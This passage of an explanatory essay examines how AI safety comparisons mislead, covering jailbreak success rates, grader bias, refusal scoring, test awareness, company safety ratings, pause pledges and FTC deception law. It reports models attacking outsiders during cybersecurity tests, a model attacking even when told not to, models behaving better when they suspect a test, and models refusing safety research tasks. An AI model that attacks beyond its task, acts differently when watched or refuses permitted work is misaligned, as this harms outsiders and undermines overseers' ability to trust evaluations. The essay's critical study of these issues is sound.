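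*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison that mixed the two kinds of score. Researchers reported that their new attack method succeeded 89% of the time against one of Meta's Llama 2 models, while an older method succeeded 31% of the time. But they counted the best of 392 responses to each request for the new method, and only one response for the older method. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try leads to at least one success 98% of the time.

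Chouldechova and colleagues also gave a Llama 2 model the same 160 requests repeatedly, with no special attack. They allowed 50 tries per request and made the model's answers more varied, and at least one try worked for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study, a single try had worked for 31%. The two studies used different graders, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the change of grader alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

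### Bad questions and uneven graders

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable things, and each must be a valid measurement of what it is supposed to estimate. Comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response is the same kind of mistake as comparing the two-year survival of patients on a new drug with the three-year survival of patients on an old one.

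The choice of attack can make a comparison unfair even when every product is attacked the same number of times. Some attackers develop a method on one model and then use it on others. The first model will tend to look weaker because the attack was fitted to it. A developer can also make its own model look stronger than its rivals' by comparing them on an attack it has already trained its model to resist.

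Test requests can also be less harmful than they look. The 160 requests above were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in only one case, with seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A chatbot may therefore answer most of them without being dangerous, or refuse them all because it is overcautious.

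A grader that is equally accurate on every product can still make one look safer than another. Suppose two chatbots each give harmful answers to half of the requests, and the grader judges 80% of each chatbot's answers correctly. For the first chatbot, it flags 76% of the harmful answers and 16% of the harmless ones. For the second, it flags 90% of the harmful answers and 30% of the harmless ones. The measured rates of harmful answers are then 46% for the first chatbot (0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16%) and 60% for the second (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30%). The second looks 14 percentage points worse, although the two are equally safe.

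Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two automated graders often misread one of Claude 2.1's safe responses as harmful, a mistake the graders rarely made with other models. The researchers recommend that testers publish the grader's error rates separately for each product. A single overall error rate can't reveal this kind of bias.

### The app and the developer interface

NPR reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong shortly before the US midterm elections (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). The story drew on a study of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives the results for October. Of the answers about how to vote, 13.9% were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead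 a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one time in four and ChatGPT's one time in ten.

Claude, which had done best with would-be attackers, did much worse than ChatGPT on voting. Anthropic replied that the researchers had run part of the study through its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies build Claude into their own software. Some of the Claude app's safeguards may therefore have been inactive.

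The nonprofit said that it had separately compared Claude's answers through the API and on the web and found them comparable. If so, the interface explains little of Claude's high error rate. But the comparison was internal and would be more convincing if the nonprofit published the questions and both sets of answers. Anthropic could also settle this by putting the same questions to its app. Until then, the results are a reason to check Claude's answers about voting, but a weak basis for saying exactly how much worse it is than ChatGPT.

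Persistence also mattered in NPR's own test of five chatbots. All five declined to recommend candidates when reporters first asked, but after two or three prompts, all but Gemini supplied lists. A test that recorded only the first answers would have found no difference between them.

OpenAI complained that this test tried to draw out a particular response and didn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT. Anthropic similarly said that requests for advice on who or what to vote for appeared in about 0.01% of a sample of US conversations with Claude. Both companies are right that NPR's test doesn't measure how often voters receive such lists. But NPR wanted to know whether the chatbots would keep refusing, and a tester can find that out only by pushing a little.

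Tests of dangerous abilities often remove safeguards on purpose. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in its *Incident Report* that it tests models with some safety filters disabled to learn what they can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI had disabled the cybersecurity safeguards that come with Anthropic's general-release models. As with OpenAI's computer-use test, the results are for a model without its usual protections.

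### New versions under old names

AI companies can replace the model behind a product, as OpenAI can with ChatGPT, while keeping the same name, app and subscription. They can then keep advertising a good test result from the old model, or dismiss a bad one by saying that the model has since improved.

Newer versions aren't always safer. CCDH also tested GPT-4 and GPT-5 with prompts about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and substance abuse. In slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), it reported that 53% of GPT-5's responses contained harmful content, compared with 43% of GPT-4's. With 100 prompts per model, the gap could be due to chance, but the result is no reason to assume that a new version must have fixed the problem.

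A fair comparison needs to give the exact version of each model and the date of the test, and it is out of date once either product changes. The GAO told the companies what it had found, and before it published its report, they said they had improved their safeguards. Only a new test could show how much those improvements helped.

### Testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried to make their safety tests more comparable by running some of their internal tests on each other's public models. They relaxed some of the usual external safeguards for these tests, and both published their results that August.

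Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. o3 and o4-mini refused fewer questions but made more mistakes.

This was better than comparing figures from each company's system card, because each company gave both sets of models the same test. Some of the results favored the competitor, which makes them more believable. But each company chose its own tests and knew its own models better than its rival's, so it could more easily get its own models to perform well. Neither company presented the exercise as a precise ranking. The companies have since replaced the models they tested, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

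### When refusing improves the score

OpenAI's result for Claude also raises the question of how a test should count refusals. Suppose two models are each asked 100 factual questions. The cautious one refuses 70 and gets 25 right and 5 wrong. The other refuses 10 and gets 65 right and 25 wrong.

The cautious model gets 5% of all questions wrong and the other model gets 25% wrong, a fivefold difference. Among the questions each model answered, the error rates are 17% and 28%, which is much closer. The cautious model also gave 40 fewer correct answers. From the same 100 questions, its maker could advertise "80% fewer errors", and the other model's maker could advertise more than twice as many correct answers.

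A chatbot could have done very well in the CCDH study by refusing every question about guns or school buildings. CCDH's scenarios all involved planned violence, so the study couldn't show how each chatbot responds to innocent questions, such as a hunter asking about guns or a new pupil asking for directions around school. Testers can pair each harmful request with a similar innocent one to find out whether a chatbot recognizes harmful requests or just refuses the whole subject.

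AISI ran into this problem when it tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, frequently refused research tasks. A model that refuses a task can't sabotage it, so the lack of sabotage is weaker evidence that those two models are safe than it would be for a model that did all the work. The refusals also do harm if they delay research that would make AI safer.

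### The same models in the opposite order

Even careful testers can rank the same models in opposite ways. In a July 2026 test at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how common this was (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Each challenge gave a model a permitted target, and the researchers measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider instead.

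Three of the eight models also appeared in OpenAI's test of unintended outcomes when a model operates a computer:

| Model | Unintended outcomes in OpenAI's test | Attacks on outsiders in AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | 1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 7% |

Astra did best of the three in OpenAI's test and worst in AISI's. Both teams of testers turned off protections that customers normally get, so the lack of those protections can't explain the reversal. The two tests cover different dangers, and a model that rarely deletes the wrong file may still go too far when stuck on a hacking challenge.

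AISI's figure for Astra may also be too high. In 89% of its runs, Astra's written reasoning described its tool results as fabricated. They were, because the challenge was a simulation, and Astra might have been more careful if it had believed the victims were real people. The attacks still broke the limits of the task. Together, the two columns give little reason to call Astra either "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world" or the least aligned.

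Two models can also get the same score for different reasons. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both attacked in 0% of runs. In its reasoning, Opus 5.5 mostly rejected an attack as harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 might therefore attack if doing so were easier.

The researchers also replayed the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the target was a real, uninvolved person. With all 16, Mythos 5 attacked in every run, although it usually acknowledged, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs. Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, if asked, that attacking would cause harm. A safety test consisting only of questions would have made all six models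 look far safer than they were.

### When a model suspects a test

Anthropic's newer models attacked outsiders much less often in AISI's simulated challenges. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic could present this as a dramatic improvement in safety, even though the newer models also reasoned that they might be in a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs.

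Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that somebody is testing it. A model that behaves safely only when it recognizes a test can get good results and still be dangerous in ordinary use. Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that they couldn't confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change.

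Test awareness alone could explain Opus 5's 1% attack rate only if the model suspected a test in about 98% of runs. This assumes that it never attacks when it suspects a test and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, in 60% of runs. Under the same assumptions, the figure for Mythos 5.1 is 99.5%. If the models suspected a test much less often than that, at least part of the improvement must have another cause. But a model may recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning, so counting the runs in which it mentions a suspicion could give too low a figure.

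Anthropic has examined models' internal workings for unspoken awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), by the LessWrong writer cheema, discusses the results. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioral audit, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. The shares were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic published almost nothing about how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behavior.

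Awareness of being tested could have a modest effect on a comparison. Suppose Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5 each misbehaved in 1% of audit transcripts, and never when this awareness shaped their choices. All of Mythos 5.2's misbehavior would then be in the other 57% of its transcripts, at a rate of about 1.8%, and all of Opus 5's in the other 68%, at about 1.5%. The two models would look equally safe in the audit, but Mythos 5.2 would misbehave slightly more often when neither suspected a test.

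Testers can reduce the problem by making tests harder to recognize. UK AISI built a more realistic simulation of a coding agent working inside an AI company, and models were substantially less likely to consider that they might be in a test than in the standard version of the same software. Developers could also report misbehavior separately for runs with and without signs that the model suspected a test. If a newer model still misbehaved less in the runs without those signs, its developer would have much stronger evidence that the improvement will carry over to ordinary use.

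## Differences between companies: ratings, promises and incidents

A test result goes out of date when a company replaces the model, so a buyer may prefer to judge the company. A company that took care with its last model will probably take care with the next one. Outsiders can look at the grades experts give companies, the promises companies publish and the records of past incidents.

### A report card for nine companies

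The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a report card from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer edition, published in July, covers nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered.

Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew best, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C), averaged the grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

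These are the overall results, with the grades for two of the domains:

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- | F |
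| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" here means how well a company has prepared for the extreme risks of future systems that could match or exceed human abilities.

### A lead of 0.38 points

Anthropic could truthfully advertise itself as the top-rated AI company for safety. Its lead over OpenAI is 0.38 points, about one step on the grading scale, where a C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- 2.7. If the seven reviewers disagreed widely, another panel might not put Anthropic first, but nobody outside the institute can find out how much they disagreed.

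Anthropic's lead of about 0.4 points is solid if all seven reviewers put it ahead by about that much. But the average lead would be almost the same if five of them put Anthropic 0.9 points ahead and the other two put OpenAI 0.9 points ahead. In that case, the 95% confidence interval for the lead would run from −0.4 to 1.2 points, and OpenAI could easily come first with a different panel. (This assumes that every reviewer graded every domain, which they didn't. The interval extends about 2.4 standard errors on either side, instead of 1.96, because there are only seven reviewers.) Confidentiality may help reviewers grade frankly, but the institute could publish the spread of the grades without revealing who gave which.

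Letter grades can make small differences look larger. OpenAI scored 2.28, which is 0.02 points short of a C+. The scorecard lists a C, but a passage in the same report lists a C+. OpenAI got a C+ in the previous edition, and slightly higher grades from one reviewer could have kept it there. Between the two editions, the institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel. The lower grade in July therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI became less careful.

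Much of Anthropic's lead comes from domains that have little to do with how a chatbot behaves. The two companies got the same letter grades for risk assessment and existential safety. If the letter grades in the other four domains are converted back to numbers, governance and information sharing account for about 60% of the difference. These two domains include a company's legal structure, its whistleblower protections and its openness about how it wants its models to behave. Employees and regulators have good reason to care about these things, but they are weak evidence about which product gives safer advice.

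### The gap to the bottom

A change of reviewers is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Anthropic scored 2.0 points higher than xAI. If reviewers disagreed about those two companies as widely as in the example above, the interval for that gap would still run from about 1.2 to 2.8 points. The three leading companies also scored higher than xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in all six domains.

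Some of this gap may reflect poor disclosure rather than poor practice. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling the two apart and that it can't verify what companies say about themselves. None of the bottom three answered its survey, and answering is itself one of the 37 indicators. But poor disclosure doesn't explain the whole gap. xAI has published a safety framework, a policy on which dangers a company tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them, but the reviewers thought it gave nobody clear authority to act. xAI also failed on current harms, where one criticism concerned reports that its chatbot Grok had generated child sexual abuse material on a large scale.

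Mistral publishes its models for others to run and modify. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company argued that the Index penalizes this approach, because customers decide how to deploy the models and can add whatever controls they need. This is a fair objection to any indicator that assumes a company can supervise its models in use, but it doesn't excuse lacking a safety framework or doing badly on safety benchmarks, which several of the indicators measure.

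Axios also noted that the institute has long campaigned against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Publishing the individual grades wouldn't reveal the effect of an outlook that all the reviewers share, because it wouldn't make their grades differ. Such an outlook may have lowered every company's grade for existential safety without changing the order much. But it could count against a company whose leaders play down extreme risks, as the reviewers thought Mistral's did. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Someone who opposes such a ban would presumably not want a company's position on it to affect its safety grade.

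### Coming first with a C+

The reviewers graded the companies against fixed standards, so one could rank first even if all nine did badly. The institute writes that no company exceeds a C- on existential safety, but the best grade in its table is a D+. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing the risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". No company had run a controlled experiment with human participants to test whether its flagship model makes people better at causing serious harm, and almost none had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety tests.

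In its discussion of risk assessment, the Index warns that companies invite the charge of safety-washing by "pushing their product as safer than alternatives" when the differences are marginal for the largest risks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ in risk assessment. The grades give a customer worried about those risks little reason to choose one of the three over another.

The Index also grades practices more than products. Only four of its 37 indicators are scores on safety benchmarks. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra came out. Good practices should make a bad product less likely, but the Index doesn't show by how much. It gives a buyer a reason to ask more questions of xAI than of Google, but much less reason to prefer Anthropic to OpenAI.

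### Pledges to pause

Five of the nine companies have published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. In their frameworks, some of these companies used to promise that they would stop if a model came close to a specified danger and they didn't have adequate safeguards.

According to the Future of Life Institute, four companies have since weakened or abandoned such pledges. Anthropic had committed to pausing on its own, but now says only that it will consider a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind has in effect dropped the pause commitments in its earlier versions, and Meta has retreated too. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat in particular for undermining safety frameworks "across the board".

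The usual reason for making a pause depend on competitors also pausing is that a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. The companies' public statements in 2026 follow this reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development of the most advanced models, and Google DeepMind's chief executive expressed support for a pause. But a pause would begin only if several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, agreed to stop simultaneously on terms that each could verify. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals did not define what would start or end a pause.

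A promise to pause only if competitors do is poor evidence about the company that makes it, though the companies may be right that stopping alone would achieve little. If four companies each promise to pause once the other three do, they can all keep their promises forever without any of them pausing. Since all four have moved toward conditional promises, a buyer can't use these pledges to tell the companies apart.

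Weakening a safety promise doesn't make a company worse than one that never promised anything. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have published no safety framework, so they have no pledge to weaken. A list of broken promises would leave them out and include the four companies that once committed to more.

### What makes a promise worth something

A promise to "take safety seriously" provides no evidence because no conduct would clearly break it. Outsiders can more easily hold a company to a promise that contains a measurable threshold, such as a percentage on a named test. The Index found that the companies' frameworks rarely contain such numbers.

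Outsiders also need to be able to check whether the model has reached the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that people were talking about "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies before the science could support it. Companies rarely make structured, standardized claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test might only mean that training taught the model to do well on such tests.

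Finally, the company has to face consequences for breaking the promise. OpenAI's leadership can overrule the internal group that advises on safety. A company that rewrites a voluntary policy mainly risks its reputation, and the recent retreats suggest that this risk is modest. For example, Anthropic still came first in the Index after weakening its pledge.

### A threshold of two

Anthropic's policy contains one numerical threshold, which concerns AI that speeds up AI development (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic will have reached it when it observes or expects overall progress in its models' abilities at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI, not just from extra computing power.

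In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the public version described research as significantly faster with AI's help but not yet twice as fast. METR also read a private version, which Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was slightly below two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of the main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

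The statement "not yet by a factor of 2" therefore accurately described the central estimate, but it left out that the estimate was only 0.03 below 2. That gap is far too small to matter when the measurement is this uncertain. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low. It disagreed about the warning threshold, which it thought the models might plausibly have crossed already. METR (2026) had been harsher in May about Anthropic's February report, finding that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with too few people and questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk.

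METR published its own estimate in November, concluding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be above or below two. Cotra, who had no part in the assessment, concluded from it and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold.

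In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Having a number in the policy is clearly better than having none, since it gave METR something definite to dispute. But the words "observe or expect" still left Anthropic a good deal of discretion over when to announce that it had met the threshold.

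### An outside check with the evidence removed

Few outsiders have seen as much of an AI company as METR saw of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. The team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic called this "employee-like access" and promised that METR would publish its results.

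Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR wrote on the first page that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the material could accelerate other AI developers.

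This is a respectable reason, particularly in a report about how fast AI is advancing. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and outsiders can't tell whether it is true without seeing the redacted text. When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on December 4 that the company could not supply the missing information. White (2026) conceded in that letter that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to have a report at all, and suggested that the US Congress demand the full version.

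Readers therefore have to trust METR. The main reason to do so is that it published conclusions Anthropic had avoided stating in public. A reason for caution is that METR needs AI companies to cooperate with this kind of work, and a company that dislikes one assessment can decline the next.

None of this shows that Anthropic is less candid than its competitors. METR could criticize the difference between the public and private reports only because Anthropic let it read both. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but its home page features no equivalent assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at any of them. If one of those companies also described an estimate of 1.97 as "not yet" two, the public would probably not hear about it.

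### Models that left their tests

In the summer of 2026, several companies admitted that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. OpenAI was first, disclosing on July 21 that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests, according to *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026). By July 30 it had found three incidents. One Claude model got into an organization's live database. Another published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned about 9,000 targets.

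Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. Meta and Google also confirmed cases. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude was supposed to be in a simulation without internet access, and was told that it was, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: reasoning their way to convenient conclusions and being willing to do harm to complete a narrow task.

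The attack by Claude Mythos 5 during a test at Britain's AI Security Institute is a separate case, in which the testers had connected the model to the internet on purpose.

### Why a count of incidents can't rank companies

Adding these cases up does not show that Claude is more dangerous than Meta's models. Even the total for Anthropic depends on what one counts. The company reported four incidents, or five with the British one. TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026) notes that the first three took place over six test runs. Counting affected computers would give a much larger number than counting organizations.

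The numbers of incidents are also very small. If two companies' models were equally dangerous and the companies tested them equally often, there would still be a three in eight chance that five incidents would split four to one or five to none.

In reality the companies don't test equally often, and they don't search equally hard or publish everything they find. These differences can reverse a ranking, as two invented companies show:

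| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs in which a break-in was possible | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Break-ins that happened | 10 | 10 |
| Break-ins that the company found | 8 | 2 |
| Break-ins that it made public | 8 | 1 |

In these tests, company B's models broke in once in every 20,000 runs, five times as often as company A's (once in every 100,000). But a newspaper would report eight incidents at A and one at B.

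The number of incidents a company reports can depend on how thoroughly it searches. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and published a total of three incidents. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, it noticed that it had missed a set of tests that also had internet access, and it found a fourth incident in them. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of these for closer review by Claude, and the company found no further cases as serious. No comparable figures show how thoroughly Anthropic's rivals have searched.

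Dividing incidents by the number of tests gives a useful rate only if the total counts the right tests. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Four incidents among 481 million transcripts is a much lower rate, but most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so the model probably had no chance to attack anyone. A buyer would want to know how often a model attacks when it can reach a real system and has something to gain. If only 600 of the 141,006 runs met those conditions, the rate would be one in a hundred.

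The incidents are also weak evidence about the products on sale, because Anthropic had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards in all four of its cases, as testers often do. They are better evidence about the underlying models and how carefully the companies and their contractors isolate them. But luck also affects whether a company has incidents, since one with identical models and a more careful contractor could have had none.

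### When honesty looks like failure

A company that searches its records for incidents and publishes what it finds can end up with a worse reputation than one that does neither. The AI Safety Index gives credit for reporting serious incidents under "information sharing", but it also considers the incidents themselves under "current harms". Reporting an incident could therefore raise one of a company's grades and lower another, while a company that kept quiet might avoid the lower grade.

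ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic disclosed in its report a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter for dangerous content. The company then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Missing the gap for so long was a failure that customers are entitled to hold against Anthropic, but they can't conclude that other companies' filters worked better, because they don't know whether those companies checked.

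The same applies to the January break-in. Anthropic took about seven months to discover it, which counts against the company's monitoring at the time, though the later search of 481 million transcripts is evidence in favor of its monitoring since.

How a company responds to an incident may reveal more than the number of incidents it reports. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed down reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, to improve safety. Slowing down requires a sacrifice, so it is stronger evidence of concern than a new pledge would be. But outsiders can't easily check how long the delay lasted or how it affected the models.

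METR has published a brief investigation of the OpenAI incident, and Anthropic has said it plans to work with METR on an independent review of its own. If METR asks both companies the same questions about access, safeguards and how they searched their records, its findings would allow a fairer comparison than the companies' own accounts.

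## What the law requires of a claim to be safer

Government lawyers can make an AI company show them the evidence behind a safety claim, which other outsiders can rarely do. In the United States, their main tool is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this law, and the states have similar laws. Congress banned deceptive practices in 1938, and courts have since applied the ban to several companies that presented their products as slightly less harmful than their rivals'.

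### What counts as deception

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC presumes that safety claims are material, and it doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it gives, so a company can break the law with a sentence that is literally true. If a company advertises "half as many unsafe answers", its express claim is that the rate halved on some test. Many customers would also infer that they are less likely to be harmed, and the company is responsible for that implied claim. If the company aims the advertisement at a particular group, such as children or hospital managers, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group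 would understand it.

Some boasts are too vague to be factual claims. Lawyers call them puffery, meaning praise that nobody could check and no reasonable customer would rely on. In 2000, a federal appeals court decided that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery on its own. But Papa John's had also run advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's, and the court found that these had turned the slogan into a misleading factual claim. Pizza Hut had sued under a separate law that lets competitors challenge false advertising, but it still lost because it hadn't shown that the slogan affected what people bought.

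No court has yet drawn this line for comparisons between chatbots, but the same principles suggest roughly the following:

| Claim | What customers would probably take it to mean | Evidence the company would need |
|---|---|---|
| "We care about safety" | Nothing that anyone could check | Usually none |
| "Our safest model yet" | It does less harm than the company's earlier models | Fair tests of the old and new models |
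| "Half as many unsafe answers on test T" | The rate halved on T, and users will probably come to less harm | The results, and a reason to think T predicts harm in use |
| "Safer than X" | Users will come to less harm than they would with X | Tests of both current products, as sold, on the main harms |

A company must already have this evidence, known as substantiation, when it makes the claim. The FTC announced this rule in 1972 in a case about a sunburn remedy. A company that tests its claim only after advertising it has broken the rule, even if the test supports the claim. The amount of evidence it needs depends on the kind of claim, the harm if the claim is false, the cost of getting better evidence and what experts in the field consider adequate. For claims about health and safety, the FTC generally expects reliable scientific evidence.

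The company that tested each chatbot on 200 prompts therefore had little basis for claiming that its new chatbot was safer, because the result was compatible with the new chatbot being slightly worse than the rival.

### Old Gold and the lowest tar

In the 1940s, *Reader's Digest* had a laboratory test seven leading cigarette brands. The laboratory concluded that the differences were too small to justify choosing any brand as less harmful. The magazine told smokers they could stop worrying about which brand to choose, because all of them were about equally deadly.

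Old Gold happened to come out lowest in nicotine and in tars and resins. Its maker, P. Lorillard, advertised this in newspapers and on the radio, told readers to look up the article and predicted they would switch to Old Gold. The FTC ordered the company to stop, and the federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit upheld the order in *P. Lorillard Co. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1950).

Lorillard argued that it had only repeated what the magazine had truthfully printed. The judges answered that "to tell less than the whole truth is a well known method of deception". Almost anyone who saw the advertisements would think that Old Gold was less harmful, but medical experts had testified that the differences between brands could not affect a smoker. An expert also testified that the nicotine and tar in each brand varied by place and over time, and that manufacturers could not practically control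 this, so Old Gold might not have come first in another test.

This is safety-washing based on a marginal difference, and the court condemned it decades before anyone used the term. A company would come close to doing the same if it advertised first place in the AI Safety Index as proof that its chatbot was the least dangerous, because the Index warns that differences between the companies are marginal for the largest risks. The variation in tar levels also resembles the way AI products can change after a test.

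The Lorillard case is a poor guide when AI products differ widely. The experts who testified against Lorillard were discussing practically identical brands, while agents in Gray Swan's test cheated in anywhere from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs. The FTC also had doctors who could say how slightly less nicotine affects a smoker, but nobody can yet say with similar confidence how much harm a company prevents by lowering its score on a safety benchmark by one point.

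Lorillard could still make narrow claims that were true. The order barred it from saying that the extra length of its Beech-Nut cigarettes filtered out the harmful properties of the smoke, but allowed it to say that the smoke was cooler and less irritating while the extra length was burning.

### Bayer and the higher score

The FTC lost a similar case thirteen years later. It had paid for a study of five painkillers, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in December 1962. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in how quickly, how well or for how long the drugs relieved pain. Fifteen minutes after a dose, Bayer Aspirin had a pain-relief score of 0.94 and Excedrin 0.90, with a standard error of 0.124. If 0.124 was the standard error of each score and the scores were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.04 difference runs from about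 −0.30 to 0.38.

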